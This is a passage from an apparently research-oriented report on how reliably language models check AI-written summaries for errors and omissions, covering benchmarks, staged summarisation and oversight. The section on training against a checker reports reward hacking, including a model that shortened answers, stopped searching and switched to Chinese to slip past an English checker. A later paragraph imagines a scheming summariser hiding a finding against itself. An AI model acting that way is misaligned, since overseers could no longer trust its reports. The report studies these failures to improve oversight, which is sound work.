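| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 (0.730–0.880) | 0.740 (0.650–0.820) |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 (0.610–0.750) | 0.670 (0.600–0.740) |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 (0.760–0.900) | 0.830 (0.750–0.900) |
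| MiniCheck-7B | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.420 | 0.310 |

The researchers conclude that accuracy tends to decline as the source gets longer. The evidence for this is weak among the commercial models, because there were only 100 summaries at each of the two longer lengths. The margin of error for a change between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens is therefore about ten percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 8.5 points, GPT-5.2-chat dropped 4.5 and DeepSeek-v4-flash rose 4.5, all within that margin. The choice of model has a clearer effect. At 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v4-flash is 16 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is hard to attribute to chance.

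*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found similarly mixed effects for the length of the text being judged, rather than the length of the source. Judges did better on longer texts in some datasets and worse in others.

MiniCheck did fairly well in the test with harmless edits, but a checker can be very consistent there by approving almost everything. In this test, MiniCheck caught none of the 50 false summaries at the longest length. Some scores are below 0.5 partly because the researchers counted missing or unusable verdicts as wrong.

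Models with the same balanced accuracy can also differ greatly in the type of mistake they make. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-v3 both score 0.670 at 100,000 tokens. Claude caught 68% of the false summaries and passed 66% of the faithful ones, while DeepSeek-v3 caught only 36% but passed 98%.

The checkers found some errors much more easily than others. GPT-5.2-chat identified 83% of wrong numbers but only 36% of events in the wrong order. Wrong numbers can still be difficult to catch when the source contains several similar ones. In one novel, an emperor leads 40,000 men against a rebellion, while another 70,000 have gone to a different war. The summary put 70,000 men in the campaign against the rebels, and DeepSeek-v4-flash gave it a perfect score. GLM, an open model, made the opposite mistake when it reported several errors in a faithful summary, with "corrections" that were the same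 as the original wording.

Scores also depended on how the check was designed. Putting the summary before the source instead of after it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score at 64,000 tokens from 0.680 to 0.400. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its score at 100,000 tokens from 0.670 to 0.750, but lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 0.670 to 0.610. A majority vote of DeepSeek-v4-flash, GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.820 at 16,000 tokens, against 0.785 for the best single model, but at 64,000 and 100,000 tokens it was no better than DeepSeek-v4-flash alone.

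The researchers also tried a retrieval method. They split each summary into short pieces, compared each piece with the matching part of the novel, and rechecked any failures against the full text. A summary passed only if every piece did. With DeepSeek-v3 at 100,000 tokens, the method caught 92% of the false summaries but passed only 8% of the faithful ones. Because one failed piece fails the whole summary, even a low rate of false alarms can reject most faithful summaries. If a checker wrongly fails 5% of pieces, independently of each other, a faithful summary with 20 pieces has only a 36% chance of passing. GPT-5.2-chat made fewer such mistakes and did about as well with retrieval as without it.

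Training on similar examples raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.480 to 0.760 at 100,000 tokens. Because the training and test examples were made the same way, the model may partly have learned to recognise how the researchers produced false summaries. The results may also overstate how well models check reports or novels that are new to them, because the English sources include classics such as *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*, which were probably in the models' training data.

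### Newer models and simpler facts

Newer models can check simple facts in much longer sources. *VELC-Bench* (Dilmegani, July 2026) gave Claude Fable 5 an 850,000-token file and asked it to verify company figures, such as Adobe's revenue for one quarter. The model accepted 90% of the correct figures and rejected 94% of the wrong ones. Each rate is based on 50 claims, so the true rates could plausibly be from about 78% to 97% for correct figures and from about 83% to 99% for wrong ones.

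The model used search tools instead of reading the whole file, and every wrong figure was off by at least 8%. This test is close to the best case for automatic checking, because each claim makes clear exactly what to look for and one passage is enough to settle it. The result supports using such a system to check the dates and amounts in a report, but it provides little evidence about how well the system would check claims such as "Nobody has ever replaced the bearings".

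A judge's ranking on one benchmark is also a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that models moved by as many as 14 places between benchmarks. Judges that gave the same verdict each time often had a strong position bias, meaning the order of the answers influenced their choice. Zhang and colleagues showed that the human labels behind such rankings also contain mistakes. A council that wants to use a checker should therefore test it on the council's own reports, with the errors it most needs to catch.

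### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a collection of summaries contains 200 claims, 10 of them false, and a checker is right 75% of the time on true and false claims alike. It will flag 7 or 8 of the false claims, but also about 47 of the 190 true ones. Only about 14% of the roughly 55 flagged claims are actually false, and the 145 or so claims that the checker passes still include two or three false ones.

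The flags still save work. A reviewer who checked the 55 flagged claims would find seven or eight errors, compared with two or three in 55 claims chosen at random. Checking 55 claims would take less than two hours, and checking all 200 about six and a half, if each took 116 seconds, the time people in Krishna and colleagues' study needed for each of the first clauses they checked. But a reviewer who finds that six out of seven flags are false alarms may start to dismiss flags without checking them.

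The table shows how the result depends on the checker and on how many claims are false. The last two rows use the rates of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-v3 at 100,000 tokens in *LongNovel*. Those rates are for whole summaries, but the table applies them to single claims.

| False claims among 200 | False claims the checker catches | True claims it passes | Claims flagged | Real errors among them | Share of flags that are real |
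|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 75% | 55 | 7.5 | 14% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 19 | 9.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 51 | 1.5 | 3% |
| 10 | 68% | 66% | 71 | 6.8 | 10% |
| 10 | 36% | 98% | 7 | 3.6 | 49% |

Flags from the same checker become less useful as summarisers improve. When only 2 of the 200 claims are false, the checker still raises almost as many flags, but 97% of them are false alarms.

The last two rows have the same balanced accuracy but suit different purposes. An officer with only a few minutes would prefer seven flags, half of them real, though most of the false claims would get through. If an error could cost lives, it may be worth making 71 checks to find seven errors. False alarms matter less to someone who only wants to estimate an error rate, because a random sample of human verdicts can correct for them.

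Asking the judge for evidence reduces false alarms somewhat. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

### When the checker's score becomes the training target

Developers can also train the summariser using a checker's score instead of a reward model's. This costs far less than human ratings, but the summariser can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

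OpenAI researchers observed this problem early on with a reward model that predicted which summaries of Reddit posts people would prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained summarisers against it using the reward

R = r − β log(π / π₀)

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *π* is the probability the summariser in training assigns to the summary, and *π₀* is the probability the original summariser assigns to it. The second term penalises the summariser for moving too far from the original, and a smaller *β* weakens the penalty. People liked the summaries better after a little optimisation, but as it continued, their actual preference fell while the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries people liked less. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

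Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern with ROUGE, an older measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked earlier and at a lower level than with the reward model. ROUGE agreed with people on 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained without human feedback, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a model trained with it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes later simulations in which larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

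Training against a faithfulness checker can still make summaries better. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) rewarded a model when an entailment checker found its summaries of BBC articles consistent with the source. The share that passed the checker rose from 64% to 95%. In a sample of 100 summaries, human judges found that the article fully supported 27% before training and 57% afterwards. They also considered the new summaries more relevant and concise. The average summary shrank from about 22 words to 18 and reused more words from the article.

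However, the checker became much less useful for finding the errors that remained. Before training, it rejected 36% of summaries while people rejected 73%, so it could have caught at most half of the ones people rejected. After training, it rejected 5% while people rejected 43%, so it could have caught at most one in eight. The comparison is rough because people judged only a sample and were told to reject any slight deviation. But a council that used the same checker to monitor this summariser would see a 5% failure rate and could easily conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

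Later work shows how models can exploit a checker. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search medical literature and answer questions. The checker scored each claim in an answer +1 if the evidence supported it, 0 if the evidence was neutral and −1.5 if the evidence contradicted it, then adjusted the scores for its confidence and averaged them.

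An average like this rewards saying little. Suppose the checker is fully confident. A model that makes one claim certain to have support scores 1. If it adds four useful claims, each with an 80% chance of support and a 20% chance of contradiction, its expected score drops to 0.6.

With a GPT-based checker, the average answer shrank from 394 characters to 130. When the researchers penalised very short answers, the model stopped searching for evidence in 98% of cases. A bonus for searching brought the searches back but made the answers shorter again. When the researchers limited the number of searches and checks, the model switched to Chinese, which the English-language checker could not handle properly. They fixed this by instructing the model to answer in English.

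A weaker checker led to none of these shortcuts. It found support for only 54% of claims, compared with 86% for the GPT-based checker, yet the answers were at least as similar to physicians' answers. Ji and colleagues trained each version only once, and their task was answering questions, not summarising. Still, the incentive to make only a few safe claims applies equally to summaries.

A checker's comments can make a model's work worse when the model uses them to revise, even if it is never trained on them. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using comments from a judge that could not see the instructions the answers were supposed to follow. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without giving it any comments, the share rose to 87%.

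Rewarding summaries for usefulness instead of faithfulness can distort them too. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes summaries of user information that were rewarded according to how well they helped another model predict users' actions. One version of the reward produced summaries that focused on users' past activity and left out most of the information from other sources.

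Some newer rewards penalise both unsupported and missing content. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) trained a summariser to include the same medical concepts as a reference note. If the reward had counted only recovered concepts, the summariser could have scored well by listing every plausible diagnosis. The reward therefore also depended on the share of the summariser's concepts that were correct, which was enough to prevent such lists. In a separate evaluation of one test set, an LLM judge flagged 0.08% of claims as hallucinated.

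*SUMONE* (2026) summarises the past work of AI agents and evaluates those summaries without a reference summary. It hides blocks of the original record and has a model reconstruct them from the summary. An LLM judge then scores what share of each reconstruction is correct and what share of the original block it recovers. A length penalty prevents the summariser from copying everything. But the formula weights every hidden block equally, so a page on repainting the railings would count as much as the page with the lorry restriction.

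Developers evaluating a summariser trained in any of these ways need a measure that was not part of the reward. A different LLM judge is better than the same one, but the two may share some blind spots. Across 21 systems for summarising medical conversations, rankings by medical concepts shared with reference notes had a correlation of 0.91 with rankings by an LLM judge of faithfulness. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* cautions that both measures depend on language models, since a language model also wrote the reference notes.

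## How can a reviewer find out what a summary left out?

Even if the officer corrects the inspection date and the bridge summary becomes faithful, a councillor who reads nothing about lorries may still assume there is no weight limit. To find such an omission, the reviewer has to start from the source, and someone has to decide what in it was important enough to include.

Which omissions matter depends on what readers will use the summary for, but even people with the same training and the same purpose disagree. For *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians judge 250 facts that their software had flagged as possible omissions from AI-written hospital summaries. Of the 141 facts that at least one clinician considered meaningful omissions, they agreed on only 71. It helps if reviewers write down what a summary must contain before they read it, since fluent writing can make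 the selection of content seem natural.

### Asking a model what is missing

A model given both the source and the summary may fail to notice what is missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a much simpler version of this task in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave models the original and the shortened copy, and asked which lines were gone. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 0.71, and no model scored above 0.40 on code. When they inserted foreign lines instead of removing any, the three models they tested scored around 0.99 on poems and at least 0.86 on code.

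Fu and colleagues suspect that models handle gaps badly because the attention mechanism, which they use to relate parts of a text to each other, has nothing to attend to where text is missing. Scores rose by 36% on average when a placeholder marked each gap. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may be less reliable at finding a single omitted condition.

These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones probably do better. But a summary is meant to leave out most of its source, so the model must also judge which of the thousands of missing details matter. Most tests for omissions therefore start with a list of what the summary should contain and check for each item separately.

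### Lists of key facts

Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, describe a method called HAMLET, which has a model make the list. They applied it to 16 recent novels of about 101,000 tokens each:

1. Split the book into segments of 4,000 tokens.
2. Have GPT-4o list each segment's central theme, the ideas that support it and the details behind each idea.
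3. Have GPT-4o check the list and delete any fact that is unsupported, speculative or trivial.
4. Have GPT-4o write a question about the segment. The model under test reads the whole book and writes a summary that answers the question.
5. Have GPT-4o check which of the listed facts appear in the summary.

The result is the share of listed facts that the summary conveys. The table shows the range across six models, with examples of what each level might contain for the bridge report. Analytical questions are about a passage's deeper meaning, and narrative questions are about events.

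| Level | Example | Analytical questions | Narrative questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | The bridge needs repairs | 76–90% | 77–95% |
| Supporting idea | Corrosion has damaged the bearings | 43–54% | 43–64% |
| Detail | Lorries over 7.5 tonnes must stay off | 11–27% | 15–38% |

A summary has to leave out some details, so a low score for details isn't necessarily a fault. But the lorry restriction would count as just one detail among many, although it matters more to the council than the theme does. Deng and colleagues don't weight facts by importance, but they propose doing so in future work. They also found that summaries were most likely to omit details from the middle of a book, where coverage was up to ten percentage points lower than at the beginning or end.

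The tests covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and other models of that generation, so current models may score higher. A version of the Qwen model trained for reasoning conveyed fewer of the facts than the ordinary version (by seven percentage points), but more of its sentences were faithful (by 13 points). A developer who measured only faithfulness would have seen an improvement and missed the drop in facts conveyed.

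The easier step is checking whether a short summary contains a given fact, and GPT-4o matched expert judgements on this 98% of the time, compared with 87% for crowd workers. The list of facts to look for is less reliable, since experts disagreed with about one in ten of GPT-4o's decisions to keep a fact as significant. GPT-4o also processed only one segment at a time, so it could easily have discarded a clue whose importance becomes clear 200 pages later.

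In some fields, experts can agree in advance on what a summary should cover. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) used a checklist of 26 items that a summary of a court case should include where they apply, such as the filing date, the parties and the terms of any settlement. It compared summaries by 12 models with legal experts' summaries of 100 American civil rights cases, each about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens long. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 55% of the checklist information that the experts' summaries contained, even though its instructions defined every item. Of the checklist information it included, 67% matched the experts' summaries. The rest wasn't necessarily false, because an expert may have chosen to leave it out.

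The average hides large differences between items. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 for filing dates but 0.12, 0.11 and 0 for the three items about settlements. Settlement terms came up in only eight of the 100 cases, so missing them barely affects the overall score, though they may be what the parties care about most. Models that read the documents one segment at a time, updating the checklist as they went, recovered 28 percentage points more of the information than the top five models' summaries did on average, but they also carried early mistakes forward.

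Checklists can also leave facts out. Dou and colleagues found that 78% of the experts' summaries contained facts outside the checklist, with an average of 6.8 such facts. Checklists are also hard to fill in. The best method that worked directly from the court documents scored 46.9 out of 100, compared with 72.2 for a model that only had to extract the items from an expert's summary. A reviewer normally has no expert summary, so a fact that the summariser overlooked may be missing from the completed checklist too.

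Lin and colleagues use doctors' past choices, rather than a model's opinion, to determine what is important. For 5,000 hospital admissions, they had GPT-5-mini label which sentences in the notes were reflected in the doctor's summary. They then trained a smaller model to predict those labels. For a new admission, the smaller model picks the 100 sentences a doctor would be most likely to use, and an LLM judge flags any that the AI summary doesn't cover. This check takes less than 20 seconds and costs between $0.03 and $0.13.

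In 24 of 25 summaries, the software found at least one omission that both reviewing clinicians confirmed. A version that had GPT-5-mini rate the importance of every sentence did so in only 12. The clinicians had no decoy facts to judge, so nobody knows how readily they would have called any missing fact an omission. They also judged only what the software flagged, and finding what it missed would have required reading about 580 sentences per admission. Because the software's model learned from doctors' summaries, it will tend to overlook whatever doctors habitually leave out.

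### Planting facts in the source

Researchers can plant facts in the source documents so that they don't have to find the important ones themselves. In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) had models invent about 62 specific facts on a topic and write 100 news articles or conversations around them, with each fact appearing in at least five documents. One topic was students preparing for an exam, and one fact was that a student meditates with a certain app for 15 minutes each morning. The model under test had to read all 100 documents, about 93,000 tokens, and summarise what they contained on one subtopic, such as managing stress, citing the documents that contained each point.

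A summary scored 100 for each planted fact it fully conveyed, 50 for a partial match and 0 for an omission. Its coverage score was the average, so a summary that conveyed one fact fully, one partly and one not at all scored (100 + 50 + 0) / 3 = 50. For each fact conveyed, the citation score measured whether the summary cited all the right documents and no others. The joint score multiplied each fact's coverage and citation scores, then averaged the results.

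| Who wrote the summary | Coverage | Citations | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 76.2 | 22.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.0 | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 16.2 | 11.4 |
| People, given only relevant documents | 74.5 | 73.9 | 56.1 |

Laban and colleagues emphasised that people were far ahead of the models on the joint score. On coverage alone, Claude 3 Opus was slightly ahead of people, although it had to find the facts among all 100 documents. The human figures come from only two people and ten summaries. The main weakness of the 2024 models was in showing where a point came from, which a reviewer needs to know to check it.

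Later researchers used the same documents to compare ways of summarising. *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 models wrote short summaries and did worse than open models. *Estimating Optimal Context Length for Hybrid Retrieval-augmented Multi-document Summarization* (2025) reports that models did better when given a well-chosen amount of retrieved text than when given everything, even if they were trained on very long inputs.

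Because the researchers know what they planted, they can measure omissions without reading the documents. But each planted fact appears in five or more documents, which makes it much easier to notice than a restriction on one page of 300. The models were also told how many points to list, which a real summariser isn't. A council could run a harder test by inserting an invented restriction on a single page of an old report and checking whether the summary mentions it. Repeating this with different restrictions in different places would show how often the system leaves them out, but not whether it left a real one out of today's summary.

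Karkehabadi and colleagues alter a fact instead of adding one. If the report limits lorries to 7.5 tonnes, they would change the limit to, say, 12 tonnes and measure how much less probable a language model finds the unchanged summary:

Δ = log-probability given the original source − log-probability given the altered source

Altering the 7.5-tonne limit in the source should make a language model assign a much lower probability to a summary that mentions the limit, but hardly affect the probability of one that never mentions lorries. On 80 pairs of summaries, one with a given fact and one without, the method's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83, depending on the language model. AUROC is the chance that the method ranks a summary lacking the fact as more suspicious than one containing it, so guessing would give 0.5. But rewording the source without changing its meaning also shifted the probabilities,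 and correcting for this reduced the AUROC to about 0.6. Somebody also has to choose which fact to alter, and a reviewer who already has a fact in mind can usually just look for it in the summary.

### Answering questions from the summary alone

A reviewer can also test a summary by trying to answer questions about the source from the summary alone, which *LongSumEval* automates. Wu and colleagues did this with questions about whole books. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) scores partial answers. A model answers each question from the source and splits the answer into claims, and the score is the share of those claims that the summary supports. For the question "Which vehicles may use the bridge?", the report's answer contains two claims, that cars may cross and that heavy lorries may not. The original summary supports only the first, so it scores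 0.5.

The researchers applied this method to summaries of scientific texts and meeting transcripts that 13 models wrote under limits of 10 to 200 words. As the limit shrank, the models dropped information in a consistent order, which suggests that they rank its importance in a stable way. This ranking corresponded only weakly to ratings by 18 experts. It also differed from the models' answers when the researchers asked them directly what was important. A council therefore can't rely on a model's own description of what it will keep.

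This experiment used questions that summaries typically answer, so it could not reveal a subject that every summary ignores. Reviewers can avoid that problem by writing the questions themselves. The council officer knows that the council must decide about traffic, money and future inspections, and can check in a minute whether the summary answers a question about each. If an answer is missing, the officer can search the report for it. This is probably the easiest useful test for omissions, but it can't reveal anything the officer didn't think to ask about.

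### Reading random segments

To find omissions that nobody thought to look for, a reviewer has to read randomly chosen parts of the source. Lawyers do this in lawsuits that involve millions of documents. Software selects the documents that seem relevant, and lawyers read a random sample of the rest. They use the sample to estimate *elusion*, the share of unselected documents that are relevant.

A reviewer can check a summary for omissions by drawing segments of the source material at random, reading each one and asking whether it contains something the summary should have included but didn't.

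*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that a reviewer cannot tell how much a summary left out without looking at the excluded material. Suppose two reports are identical on every page the summary drew on, but the remaining pages contain nothing important in one report and are all important in the other. A reviewer who follows only the source links will see the same thing in both cases, so no number of these checks can put an upper limit on how much important material the summary left out.

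Reading random segments of the source is a poor way to find rare omissions. If only one of 1,000 segments is vital, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

| Segments with a vital omission, out of 1,000 | Chance that 50 random segments include one | Segments to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 10 | 40% | 258 |
| 50 | 93% | 57 |

A reviewer who wants a guarantee can't avoid this limit by searching more cleverly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that ruling out *m* or more missed items among *N* excluded ones takes a number of checks roughly proportional to *N*/*m*, even if the reviewer uses earlier results to choose each check. A reviewer who knows that engineers put restrictions near the end of their reports may well find a missed one sooner by looking there, but finding nothing there proves little about the other pages.

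A summary can also have a low elusion rate and still omit much of what matters. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 segments contain something vital and the summary conveys five of them. Only about 0.5% of the remaining segments contain something vital, yet the summary has left out half of the vital material. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes lawyers' odd preference for samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. For a million unread documents, that margin is 20,000 documents.

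The proofs also assume that reviewers always recognise an important segment when they read it, which is less realistic for a page of a novel than for a legal document. If a reviewer finds an omission and has the summary rewritten to include it, approving the new version requires a fresh sample, because the rewrite fixed the problems that the first sample exposed.

### A toy test of research summaries

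Another approach is to measure what a summary enables its reader to do, since some omissions matter only if they leave the reader unable to do something. In July 2026, researchers tried this in a small-scale version of overseeing automated research. They had in mind a developer who must use a summary of 10,000 pieces of safety research, all produced by its AI agents, to decide whether to deploy the next model.

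The experiment used 48 invented languages, with grammar rules taken from real ones. A strong model saw 100 phrases with their English translations, worked out the grammar and summarised it within a token limit. A weak model, Gemma-3-12B, then used the summary to translate 40 new phrases. Every model had a glossary, so the summary only had to convey grammar.

| What the weak model received, besides the glossary | Phrases translated correctly |
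|---|---|
| All 100 examples | 40% |
| The best summary, 150 tokens long | 43% |
| Both | 50% |

The difference between 40% and 43% is within the margin of error, so the summary was about as useful as the material it summarised. Adding the summary to the examples helped in 39 of the 48 languages, which suggests that summaries may be most useful to people who can also consult the source.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the best summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93% of phrases correctly itself, close to Opus's 99%, but its summaries helped the weak model only about as much as 15 examples did. An AI system that does good research might therefore be bad at explaining it. When summaries were limited to fewer than 150 tokens, every model had to drop some rules, and Opus was better than the others at keeping those that applied most often. As Opus's summaries grew beyond 150 tokens, the weak model's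 accuracy eventually fell by about seven percentage points, probably because wordier summaries confused it.

Overseers more often have to judge work than produce it, so the researchers also asked weak models whether a given translation was correct. Half of the translations broke one grammar rule. With a summary, Gemma judged up to 77% correctly, more than it did with all 100 examples, and longer summaries did not lower its accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B, an even weaker model, translated no better with a summary than with the glossary alone, but it judged 64% of translations correctly with a summary and 51% without one. Guessing would give 50%.

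In one variation, the researchers gave some of the examples a wrong word order, so leaving out the word-order rule was the right choice. Opus often left it out when the evidence conflicted, while Sonnet kept stating a rule even when half of the examples were wrong. These errors were random and contradicted each other, which made the conflict visible. Errors in real research may agree with each other. The UK's AI Security Institute argues that shared weights, data and training may make the outputs of AI researchers more alike than those of human researchers.

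The researchers caution that results from invented grammars may not apply to research, that some findings may be impossible for a person to understand, and that a summary may omit rare but important ones. Their measure would be slow to reveal such omissions. If a rule affects one phrase in 100, leaving it out of the summary lowers the weak model's accuracy by at most one percentage point. But if one finding in 10,000 is that a new model is dangerous, it could matter more than all the others.

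They also assume that the summariser isn't scheming, or secretly working against its overseer. A scheming summariser could report everything else accurately and leave out only the finding that counts against it. It would score almost as well as an honest one, and a reviewer who read a random 50 of the 10,000 pieces of research would have a 0.5% chance of coming across the hidden finding.

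## Does summarising in stages let people supervise each step?

Staged summarisation works up from short segments to a single final summary. The input to every step is short enough for a person to read, so a reviewer can check any step. Most people can judge in ten minutes whether a paragraph fairly summarises a page or two, though nobody can judge a summary of a long novel in that time. However, checking every step takes about as long as reading the book, and a series of good steps can still end in a poor summary.

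### A book summariser from 2021

In the main experiment, which is now dated, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 models that could take in only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, at a time, so the models could not process a whole novel at once. The researchers also could not afford to have people judge thousands of whole-novel summaries. Summarising in stages addressed both problems.

A simple program split each book into segments, preferably at chapter or paragraph breaks. A typical book needed four levels of summarising:

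| Level | Input to each step | Longest summary allowed | Steps per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| 2 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 1 | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| 3 | Up to 8 summaries from level 2 | 384 tokens | About 3 |
| 4 | The summaries from level 3 | 384 tokens | 1 |

The same model did every step. To help it follow the story, the researchers also gave it as many of its earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. When it summarised pages 5 and 6, for example, its input also included its summaries of the earlier pages.

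Training went as follows:

1. The best model so far summarises part of a book, which produces the input for the step that the researchers want to train.
2. A labeller, someone hired to provide training data, reads that input. The labeller either writes a summary of it (a *demonstration*) or picks the better of two summaries by the model (a *comparison*).
3. The summariser learns to imitate the demonstrations.
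4. The comparisons train a reward model, which scores the summariser's output during reinforcement learning.
5. The researchers repeat the cycle with the improved model. They began with the opening segments of each book, then added the first level-2 step, and finally used steps from the whole tree.

Labellers judged each summary only against its direct input. Above level 1, that input was the model's own summaries, so a labeller who approved a level-3 summary could not tell whether it matched the book. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the original text when the summaries were confusing or contradictory. They decided against it because their models could take in so little text and it would have made the labellers' task harder.

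At level 1, a labeller needed about 2.5 minutes to read the passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours on average, and summarising it took another hour. The researchers estimated that collecting examples without stages would have cost over 50 times as much per example. In the time it took to collect 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

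Supervising in stages saves time because people check only some of the steps. Reading the input and comparing two summaries at all 200 level-1 steps for one book would take about 13 hours, which is no faster than reading the book. Labellers instead judged a selection of steps from many books, and the researchers relied on the reward model to apply those judgements to the rest.

### The test on 40 books

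The researchers tested the final summaries on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new to be in the models' training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. OpenAI describes a score of 6 as similar to the average human-written summary, so most of the model's summaries were well below human quality. Labellers often found that the model had confused characters or missed the essence of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

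The summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step. People's judgments of single steps were therefore a poor guide to the quality of the final summary, even though nothing suggests that those judgments were wrong.

The researchers also tested whether the summaries contained enough information to answer questions from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. A second model, given only the summaries, scored about 21 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. The best earlier system, which searched the full text, scored 32. OpenAI called the result competitive, but corrected its original claim after learning of that earlier system.

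In an informal check of 100 questions, the researchers judged that the final summaries fully answered 10 and partly answered 12. When they included the question in the instructions for every summarising step, the summaries fully answered 29 and partly answered 8. Evidently, the model had left out many answers that were in the books because it hadn't been given the questions. Some questions also seemed to be about a different book from the one summarised, so even a perfect summary would not have answered all 100.

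A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 segments of each book, and on the step that merged them, summarised whole books about as well as models trained on every level of the tree. Labellers could therefore train a book summariser without judging anything beyond the first few thousand words, which is good news for supervision. But further training on the whole tree made the largest model noticeably worse. The researchers never established why, and could not rule out a bug. One possible reason is that labellers agreed less with each other when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, which would have made their judgements less useful at the upper levels.

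### Why good steps do not guarantee a good summary

Suppose an important fact has a 90% chance of surviving each step that it reaches. Its chance of surviving all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

A labeller who sees a step keep nine out of ten important facts would probably rate it highly, but if all four steps did the same, about a third of the important facts would be missing from the final summary. For a fact to have a 95% chance of reaching the final summary, each step would have to keep it 98.7% of the time.

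A fact is more likely to reach the final summary if the source repeats it. If the same fact appears in two distant parts of a book, and the two copies come together only at the last step, the chance that the final summary includes it rises to about 83%, assuming each copy is kept or dropped independently. A restriction on lorries that appears on only one page of a 300-page report doesn't have this advantage.

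*ConCise (2026)* makes the same point in terms of information theory. Let *Z* be the facts in one segment, *S₁* the first summary that covers them, and *S₂* and *S₃* later rewrites of it. If the later steps don't encounter the same facts again, then

I(Z; S₁) ≥ I(Z; S₂) ≥ I(Z; S₃)

where *I* measures how much a summary reveals about the facts. Rewriting a summary can lose information but can't restore it. The proposed remedy, for systems that search in several rounds before answering a question, is to add each round's conclusions to a list and never rewrite them. The list then grows with every round, which limits its use as a summary.

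False claims can also pass from one level to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is inviting her to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he wanted "her hand in marriage". A labeller who saw only that passage could easily make the same mistake. At the next level, the labeller's input would contain a marriage proposal, so they would be right to approve a summary that mentioned one. The summary of the novel would then be wrong even if everyone above the original error did their job perfectly.

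Automatic training signals can have the same weakness. *MaxIM* (2026) describes models that keep a running summary, and warns that rewarding the summary only for its usefulness can teach the model to fabricate plausible text. It suggests also rewarding each new summary for depending closely on the previous summary and the latest information. This discourages invention, but if the previous summary already contains a false marriage proposal, the added reward encourages the model to keep it.

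A summary made in stages can omit something important even when every step is accurate and sensible, because nobody could have known at the time that it mattered. In a mystery novel, a detail from an early chapter may seem trivial until the detective explains it at the end. A good summary of the early chapter would leave it out, so the model no longer has the detail when it reaches the solution. Giving the model its earlier summaries doesn't help, because they don't contain the detail.

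Themes can disappear in a similar way. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds up through many small moments, each too minor for a chapter summary. In the bridge report, 30 pages might each mention a small delay by the same contractor. A person who read the whole report would notice the pattern, but each page's summary would be right to leave the delay out, so better judgement at each step can't solve this problem.

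### Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling

Wu and colleagues took their approach from two earlier proposals for scalable oversight. One is *iterated amplification*, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, has a model answer them, and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, so it can better help the person with even harder questions in the next round. Christiano and colleagues had tried this only on simple algorithmic tasks.

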